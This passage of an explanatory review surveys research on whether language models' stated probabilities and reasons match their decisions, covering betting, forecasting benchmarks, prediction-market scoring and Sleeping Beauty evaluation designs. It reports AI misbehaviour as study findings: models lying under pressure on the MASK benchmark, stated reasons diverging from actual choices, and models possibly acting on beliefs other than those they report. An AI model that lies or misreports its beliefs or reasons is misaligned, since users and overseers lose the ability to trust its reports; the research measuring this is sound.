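log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, with β above zero. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes at some cut-off, and a small one means that its decisions are only loosely related to z.

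They fitted these values on one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so one number seems to be enough for problems of this kind.

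For the best models, a single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability therefore provides most of the information needed to predict what it will do.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether models followed the payoffs they were given, by describing the same decision in three ways. For example, they might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%, tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offer it a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't. An agent that maximises expected value should say yes in all three versions when its probability of disease is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The experiment used cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

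The weaker models' actual cut-offs depended on the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent screening. The strongest models' cut-offs differed little between the three versions and were closest to the instructed ones. Smolin and Wilder don't call the weaker models irrational, because someone who dislikes risk might reasonably treat a bet differently.

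Comparing cut-offs helps to separate some of the explanations. Because z is measured on the scale of the model's reported credences, a model that always overstated its credence would appear to need too high a probability in all three versions. A model that ignored its instructions would keep the same cut-off whether it was told 5% or 33.3%. If only the bets gave the wrong cut-off, the cause would more likely be how the model handles bets than a misreported belief.

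Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version of their statistical model to two domains and two of the three wordings, then used it to predict decisions in the third domain with the third wording. For the most capable language models, the predictions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly. This is better evidence of a common belief than a good fit to familiar prompts, which a flexible enough statistical model could achieve by learning each prompt's quirks separately.

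In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when the model gave both after the same reasoning. A model can therefore reach different conclusions about the same patient in two conversations, which may explain some of the failures in the medical tests. When they applied a similar test using their estimate of z instead of a single report, Smolin and Wilder found only small violations in the most capable models.

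### Betting against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger mismatches in an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of task. In the first, they asked the model for the probability of a future event, then gave it $100 to bet on the event at the current odds on the forecasting site Metaculus.

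They first checked that the models could do this with a fair coin. If the market gives heads a 25% chance, a bettor who values every dollar equally should put all $100 on heads, while one with logarithmic utility should bet about $33. Six of the seven models always chose the correct side, and several also bet exactly the right amount.

On real questions, models bet on the side their own forecasts favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the best bet, given their forecasts, by betting nothing.

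The odds are evidence about the event, so a model might reasonably revise its forecast after seeing them. This could explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side. If a model's forecast is 80% and the market's is 60%, a model that moves part of the way towards the market is still above 60% and should still bet on the event. Noise in the bets isn't a good explanation either, because the models mostly chose the same side whichever utility function Pal and colleagues told them to use. The two main remaining explanations are that the models' forecasts didn't reflect the probabilities that guided their bets, or that the models failed to compare their forecasts with the odds. The coin toss shows only that most of them could make the comparison when the right probability was obvious.

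In the second task, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave correct answers. A sensible model would search more often when it was less confident. Most models showed only a moderate tendency to do this, and some showed almost none. In the third, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The challenge is some evidence of a mistake, so changing the answer isn't inconsistent in itself, but a model should do so more often when it is less sure of the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

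Calibration was a poor predictor of consistency. Across the experiments, the average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, where 1 would mean that better-calibrated models were always more consistent. The correlation between consistency and task performance was 0.51. With only seven models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but there is no reason to expect calibration and consistency to be closely linked, because a model could ignore perfectly calibrated forecasts when it bets or bet consistently on very inaccurate ones.

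Pal and colleagues think that two explanations are probably both partly right. Their measures of confidence may miss whatever probability the model acts on, or the model may have no stable probability to measure. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't, and checked whether the two probabilities summed to 1. When the model stated its probabilities in words, the sum was off by 0.122 on average. When they read the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the sum was off by 0.293. With this second method, the model rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A researcher who used it could find a mismatch with the model's actions however the model acted, because the answers about the claim and its negation would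 support different actions.

These results are hard to compare directly with those of Smolin and Wilder, whose best models are newer than any Pal and colleagues tested. Deciding how to bet against a market also involves more steps than answering yes or no at stated odds. More capable models were more consistent in Smolin and Wilder's data, which suggests that newer models would bet more consistently, but neither study tests this.

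### Accepting and declining work

Models seem more consistent when the decision is about their own abilities. In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models were offered nine contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. For each, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned the result before the next offer.

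Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract. They ran 512 sequences.

Every model was overconfident, and remained so after repeated failures. But when Barkan and colleagues estimated a utility function for each model, they found that its decisions approximately maximised expected utility, given the chances of success it had stated. They attribute the models' financial losses to wrong beliefs rather than a failure to act on those beliefs.

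Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, although its stated confidence had fallen only slightly. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting, and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues interpret Sonnet's behaviour as risk aversion. If losing a dollar matters twice as much to a model as gaining one, for example, it should accept only when its chance of success is above 2/3.

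Another possible explanation is that Sonnet had learned from its failures that its estimates were too high, and allowed for this when deciding but kept reporting the inflated numbers. It would then make the same choices as a risk-averse model that believed its reports, so we can't tell a misreported belief from a different utility by estimating the utility function from the choices. The flexibility of that estimate also makes it easier for a model to look rational.

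The payoffs in this experiment also never changed, so it couldn't show whether models adjust to new ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by penalising wrong answers and letting models abstain. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly kept answering when the penalties were high. Abstaining whenever stated confidence was too low would have avoided much of the loss. Since the reports were good enough to support better decisions, the failure seems to be in how the models responded to the payoffs.

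In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) returned to the four medical settings and estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed case, a false alarm and a deferred decision. They then asked the models to describe these weights, and separately instructed them to use particular ones. All the models struggled with both. If a user specifies new weights and the estimated ones hardly change, the model isn't following the user's weights, whatever preferences it had before.

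The estimates depend on treating the reported probabilities as beliefs. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever it reports more than 20%, the calculation implies that it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If its credence were really 1/3 whenever it reported 20%, the correct ratio would be two to one. The researchers found that their results changed little when they asked for probabilities in other ways. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one prompt explains the results, but it wouldn't reveal a distortion common to all of the prompts.

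Agreement between a model's reports and its choices can also be misleading. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models without extended reasoning answer a question, report their confidence, and then either commit to the answer or abstain. Reported confidence predicted whether a model would commit better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Reported confidence may therefore partly reflect a model's readiness to commit, in which case reports and actions would agree even if the reported number was a poor estimate of the probability that the answer was correct.

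### Known probabilities and assigned payoffs

Researchers can separate errors of belief from errors of choice by giving a model problems for which they know both the correct probability and the best action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial records in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each record lists up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model judges a new case. The outcome's probability depends only on how many features are present, and the frequencies in the records match it exactly. The researchers asked the model for a probability and, separately, for decisions under nine trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms.

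They divide the expected loss from a bad decision, compared with the best one, into two parts:

- **Belief loss** is the extra loss from doing what the reported probability recommends instead of what the correct probability recommends.
- **Optimisation residual** is the extra loss from the model's actual decision, compared with what its report recommends.

Suppose the correct probability is 0.4, a false alarm has a loss of 0.3 and a missed case has a loss of 0.7. Acting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and not acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Acting is therefore better by 0.10, and it minimizes expected loss under any reported probability above 0.3.

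| Report | Decision | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Don't act | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | Don't act | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | Act | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the last row, the model reports the wrong probability but makes the right decision. A negative residual like this suggests that the model acted on a better belief than the one it reported, though a single case could also be luck.

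With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning made no errors that led to a loss at any trade-off. With three or five features, these models did incur losses, mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate. Part of this loss may come from an ambiguity in the prompt, which didn't specify that only the number of features mattered. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the correct probabilities from the exact combination of features, the loss from inaccurate beliefs fell.

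GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large optimisation residuals even with no features, when it only had to read off a frequency and apply the stated costs. These residuals could mean either that it applied the costs wrongly or that it acted on a different probability from the one it reported. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. Without reasoning, it chose the right action in 87.0% to 89.9% of cases, so it sometimes misapplied the costs even when it did not have to estimate the probability. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose correctly, so any residual in that mode is more likely to come from a gap between the probability it reported and the one it acted on.

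This design separates the explanations better than the others do. A model can still substitute its own payoffs for the assigned ones, but supplying the probability shows how often it gets the payoffs wrong, for whatever reason. The problems are artificial, however, because nobody knows the correct probability for an actual patient. A model might handle a table of yes-or-no features differently from a medical history.

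Sun and colleagues also trained models on problems of this kind. Rewarding accurate reports improved the reports but didn't necessarily improve the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved the decisions without a corresponding improvement in the reports. Training on both improved both, though the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing. A developer who rewards a model only for its decisions could therefore end up with one that decides well but reports probabilities no more accurately than before.

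### Stated reasons

A model may also misreport why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. Other versions used public policies and software.

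Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, A gains 1.5 and B gains 2. They would predict that the model will choose B, mainly for its safety.

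The predicted choice was right 80.4% of the time, but the model named the predicted reason only 61.0% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match the predicted reason 25% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never called it the most important attribute, so they weren't naming attributes carelessly. When a model was asked in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, its scores matched the predicted reason about as often, at 61.3%.

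The comparison somewhat understates the models' self-knowledge. In about a fifth of cases, the statistical model predicted the wrong choice, so the attribute that contributed most to its prediction favoured the option the language model had rejected. A sensible explanation of the actual choice would hardly ever name that attribute. If none of these cases matched, the match rate in the remaining cases would be 0.610/0.804, or about 76%.

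On the policy problems, reasoning before answering raised the rate at which GPT-5-nano's stated reason matched the predicted one from 55% to 75%, but lowered Ministral-3-14B's from 66% to 46%. Ministral's choices also became harder to predict, so the drop may mean that its stated reasons became less accurate or that the simple weights no longer described how it chose.

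## How can honesty, accuracy and decision quality be scored separately?

Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely a supplier is to deliver on time, then lets the system decide whether to place a backup order. The system could fail in three ways. It might believe the chance is 60% but say 90% because the manager wants good news. It might honestly say 60% about suppliers who deliver on time only 30% of the time. Or it might correctly report 60% but skip the backup order, even though one is worth placing whenever the chance of on-time delivery is below 80%.

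An evaluator therefore has three questions to answer:

- Does the report match what the system believes? (honesty)
- Does the report match the world? (accuracy)
- Are the system's choices good, given the stakes? (decision quality)

A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. If the system believes 60% but reports 90%, and the supplier's chance really is 90%, its report is accurate but dishonest.

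### Lying and being wrong

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge instead. A model that knows more will give fewer false answers, whether or not it is willing to lie. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to lie.

Each of its 1,500 examples is about a checkable claim, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

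1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. The researchers ask it about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model identifies the answer that each response commits to, and a program compares these answers.

The model has lied if its neutral answers agree with each other but its answer under pressure contradicts them. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers say the model has no belief about the claim, so it can't lie about it. They record evasive answers separately. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake under pressure is honest but inaccurate. In the prompts, they never tell the model that new evidence has emerged, since that might change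 its belief instead of tempting it to lie.

Among the 30 models Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The second correlation may partly come from the scoring, because larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often and so had more opportunities to lie. Still, the results don't suggest that more accurate models are more honest.

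When people labelled 150 of the examples, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

Later MASK scores vary widely. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty, while Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, scored about 45%, as did the other models in the comparison. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), changing the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it answered raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

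A high honesty score on MASK may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the imposter in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. However, the game requires players to deceive each other, and MASK deliberately leaves out obvious role-play, so this isn't strong evidence against MASK.

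A more serious gap for probabilities is that MASK can miss exaggerated confidence. A model that is 60% confident of a claim could answer "yes" in neutral conditions and "certainly yes" under pressure, and MASK would score it as honest because both answers are on the same side. An evaluator could instead ask for a probability several times in neutral terms and once under pressure. If the neutral answers were 58%, 60% and 63% and the answer under pressure was 90%, the difference would be too large to be noise.

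Neither version would detect a system that misreported its belief even in the neutral conversations. The tests by Yamin and colleagues might, because they measure whether a system's choices reflect information that is missing from its reports.

### Three ways to grade a forecast

To measure accuracy, an evaluator doesn't need to know what the system believes. But there are several ways to compare forecasts with outcomes. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, present a benchmark called Prophet Arena, which asks language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model gets the same news reports and market prices. The benchmark uses three measures:

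- The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome.
- The calibration error groups similar forecasts together and averages the gaps between what the model forecast and how often the events happened. If half of a model's forecasts are 80% and those events happen 60% of the time, while the other half are 30% and those events happen 30% of the time, the error is 0.10.
- The average return comes from spending an imaginary $1 per question on the side that the model thinks is underpriced. If a "yes" ticket costs 40 cents and the model's forecast is above 40%, the $1 buys 2.5 tickets, which pay $2.50 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An average below $1 is a loss.

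The measures can rank models differently because each leaves something out. Calibration error doesn't measure how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score doesn't include the market price, so a model can score well by copying the market, which gives it no advantage as a bettor. The return depends on whether a forecast is above or below the price, but not on how far. If a model replaced every forecast above the price with 100% and every forecast below it with 0%, its return would stay the same, but its Brier score would get much worse.

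Yang and colleagues report these results for 1,367 events:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

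Grok-4 had the second-best Brier score of the five models but only the fourth-best return. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error but only the third-best Brier score. Some of these differences could be luck, since the margin of error was about 0.006 for the Brier scores and up to 10 cents for the returns.

A Brier score also means little without a baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models only the text of each question, with no news or prices. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, whereas assigning every question the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Without that baseline, the models' scores look similar to the best results in Prophet Arena. Scores varied more by type of question than by Claude model. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on the weather and 0.205 on sports.

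Tests on past events can also reward a model for knowing the outcome instead of predicting it. The model may have read about the outcome in its training data, or it may find a later news report when it searches. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) limits this by using events from after the models' training and letting the models search only Reddit posts written before a set date. It grades each forecast against the outcome and compares it with the market price on that date. Searching still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested.

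The evaluator also has to know what a reported number means. In Nel (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, five models answered "yes" or "no" to questions about future events and then gave their confidence that the answer was "yes". The study concludes that all five were overconfident and that GPT-5.2 was the worst, with a calibration error of 0.395. But GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one of 300 questions. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time. Since 40% of the events happened, about 40% of its answers would then have been right, but 65.3% were.

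GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so "no" with 90% meant a 10% chance of the event. If so, it was still overconfident, since its average confidence was 80.1%, but much less so than the published figure suggests. A consistency test that read each number as the probability of the event would also have found false contradictions between its answers and its probabilities.

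### Accurate forecasters who lose money

One way to score decisions is to let the system bet and count its profits, which depend on the betting rule as well as the forecast. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give an example with three possible outcomes, each with a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
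|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Tickets bought per $1 under the Kelly criterion | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The forecast and the market prices are both badly wrong, but the forecast is slightly closer to the truth. Its squared errors across the three outcomes add up to 0.918, compared with 0.98 for the market prices.

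The Kelly criterion tells the forecaster to divide her money in proportion to her forecast. She therefore spends 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C. Her expected payout is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = $0.72,

so she loses 28 cents per dollar on average. The Kelly criterion responds to the ratio between forecast and price. Her forecast for A is 80% of the price and her forecast for C is only 40% of it, so she buys the fewest tickets on C, the most likely outcome.

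The example also depends on which score measures accuracy. The forecaster beats the market on one score, but she bets by the Kelly rule, and a Kelly bettor's wealth grows at a rate determined by the logarithmic score. On that score, she does worse than the market (−2.73 against −2.09, where higher is better).

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still make money. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. A forecaster who gives the event a 90% chance is off by 30 percentage points, while the market is off by 10. She buys the ticket, which is worth 60 cents on average, and makes an expected profit of 10 cents.

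Gu and colleagues prove that each strictly proper scoring rule has a matching bet. Let G(p) again be an honest forecaster's expected score at the probabilities p, with higher scores better. Given a forecast p and market prices q, the number of tickets to buy on each outcome is the slope of G at p in the direction of that outcome, minus its slope at q. For the Brier score, this means buying 2(p − q) tickets on each outcome, or selling them if the number is negative. The expected profit is

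(forecaster's expected score − market's expected score) + D − trading cost.

D measures how far the forecast is from the market price and is never negative. For the Brier score, D is the squared distance between them. The trading cost arises because a large order moves the price. If D is at least this cost, the bet has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster outscores the market.

In the three-outcome example, the matching bet sells 0.32 tickets on A and 0.12 on C, and buys 0.44 on B. Ignoring the trading cost, its expected profit is 0.062 + 0.078 = $0.14. In the 90% example, counting both "yes" and "no" tickets, the forecaster's score is 0.16 worse than the market's, but D is 0.32, so her expected profit is −0.16 + 0.32 = $0.16. She profits because she disagrees with the market strongly and in the right direction.

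They also prove that, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every bet, the matching bet is the only rule with this guarantee. Any other rule will lose money in some case where the forecaster outscores the market. The guarantee covers only the sign of the expected profit, so another rule may earn more in a particular market.

They tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, using past market prices and assuming the bets wouldn't have moved those prices. The table gives the results for five of the stronger forecasters, as a percentage of the money spent.

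| Forecaster | From accuracy compared with the market | From disagreement with the market | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5, another prompt | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market with both prompts, yet it made a profit with one of them. Its 7.3% return with the other prompt could be luck. For Claude Fable 5, the Brier bet returned between 17 and 48 percentage points more than four simpler rules, such as betting only on the largest disagreements. Most of the 18 models still lost money.

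In a live trial on Kalshi, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, its return falls from 80% to 24%, which means a few trades produced much of the gain. The paper reporting the trial has a co-author who works for Kalshi Research.

Profit depends on the forecast, the betting rule and the quality of the market. An evaluator can compare forecasts by applying the same betting rule to every model's probabilities, and compare decisions by giving every model the same probabilities and letting each choose its own bets.

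### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think it was less accurate.

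The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and that nobody has established whether the newer systems also mostly copy the market. The objection is reasonable, because a system that copies an accurate price deserves a good accuracy score but would be much less useful on a question with no market.

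Contests between AI systems and current human forecasters are also close. In the summer of 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

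*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20.03 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places when people and bots were ranked together.

These comparisons mostly involve ordinary questions about what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, among the remaining challenges. Such forecasts are harder to grade because we never see what would have happened under the other result. The comparisons measure only accuracy, so a system that matches a superforecaster could still misreport its beliefs under pressure or use its forecasts poorly.

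### Scoring Sleeping Beauty

An evaluator could ask all three questions about an AI system in Sleeping Beauty's position. Suppose the system says its credence in heads is 1/2, then refuses a bet that wins £12 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Refusing is a good decision even at that credence, because the system will face the bet twice if the coin lands tails, so a plan to accept is worth ½ × £12 − ½ × £20 = −£4. An evaluator who counted the bet only once would value it at £1 and could mistake the refusal for an error.

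A test that compares the halfer's report with the stated odds of one bet would mark her as inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues' tests need not, because they leave the utility function open. The second bet can then count as part of the utility of losing, and if a loss counts as £20, a credence of 1/2 supports refusing the bet. This is an inference from how the tests work, since Yamin and colleagues used medical cases in which each decision happens once. The designs below are suggestions, not published experiments.

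If the evaluator leaves utility open, she can't tell a halfer who counts both bets from one who counts a single bet but hates losing. She can separate them by varying the coin's bias and the number of wakings. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability h, tails leads to k wakings, and the bet is on heads at even money. Accepting is the best policy if h is greater than k(1 − h), that is, if h is above k/(k + 1).

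| Wakings on tails | Cutoff for a halfer who counts every bet | Cutoff for a halfer who counts one bet and minds losses twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

With two wakings on tails, the two halfers behave identically. With one or three, they don't.

Combining the results of these versions can create a false alarm. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads. A halfer who counts every bet reports 0.7 in every version, accepts the bet when tails leads to one waking and refuses it when tails leads to three. In 100 runs of each version, she accepts at 100 wakings, of which 70 (70%) follow heads, and refuses at 160, of which 70 (44%) follow heads. Her choice therefore seems to contain information about the coin that her report leaves out, and she fails Yamin and colleagues' first test. If the evaluator counts experiments instead of wakings, the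 coin lands heads in 70% of both the runs she accepts and the runs she refuses, so she passes.

Reports can also be counted per waking or per experiment, so the evaluator should announce which she will use. With a fair coin, a halfer and a thirder should both say 1/3 if she asks what fraction of wakings follow heads, and 1/2 if she asks what fraction of experiments have heads. Each question has a correct answer, so she can grade accuracy without deciding who is right about credence. To test honesty, she can ask the same question in neutral terms and then under pressure, keeping the counting rule the same.

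She can score choices by the ex ante value of the system's policy. For the fair coin with two wakings on tails, the next table compares each agent's policy with the best one when a £10 stake can win either £12 or £30.

| Agent | Shortfall when the bet wins £12 | Shortfall when the bet wins £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer who counts one bet | £4 (accepts) | £0 (accepts) |
| Halfer who counts both bets | £0 (refuses) | £0 (accepts) |
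| Thirder who counts one bet | £0 (refuses) | £0 (accepts) |
| Thirder who counts both bets | £0 (refuses) | £5 (refuses) |

Only the halfer who ignores the second bet gets the £12 bet wrong, and only the thirder who counts the second bet twice gets the £30 bet wrong, so the evaluator needs to offer bets at several odds. The second and third agents get the same perfect score, which is fair because they make the same choices.

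### Tests with copies

An evaluator can simulate memory loss in a language model by running each waking as a new conversation with the same prompt. If the coin lands tails, the evaluator should run both conversations and add up the winnings. The same method works for the ten-decider game, with one copy of the model deciding if the coin lands heads and nine deciding if it lands tails.

Copies of a language model don't always decide alike, because models usually generate their answers partly at random. Suppose a model says "nay" 90% of the time in the ten-decider game. An evaluator who graded single answers would find that it nearly always chose the better policy. But on tails, nine independent copies would all say "nay" only 39% of the time, and the charity would almost always get nothing otherwise. The average donation is

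½ × (0.9 × $700 + 0.1 × $100) + ½ × (0.39 × $700) = about $456,

which is less than the $550 it would get if every copy always said "yea". The evaluator should therefore estimate how often the model gives each answer and work out what that mixture is worth to the group.

The prompt should tell each copy how many others there may be, and whether all copies get the same prompt and share one payoff. A decider who reports a 90% chance of tails should get full marks for accuracy if the evaluator counts deciders, even though the best plan for the group is to say "nay".

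Some philosophers would reject the ex ante standard for choices. Schwarz wouldn't call a halfer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) irrational for accepting the £12 bet, and DiGiovanni defends acting on updated beliefs even as part of a losing plan. Under the ex ante standard, a system that refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging would have a shortfall of $4,950, even though it knows that the coin has already landed tails.

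An evaluator who doesn't want to take sides could publish two scores for each choice: the value of the policy before the coin toss, and the value of the choice according to the system's reported credence and a stated decision theory. For a halfer who follows CDT and accepts the £12 bet, the scores would be −£4 and +£1.
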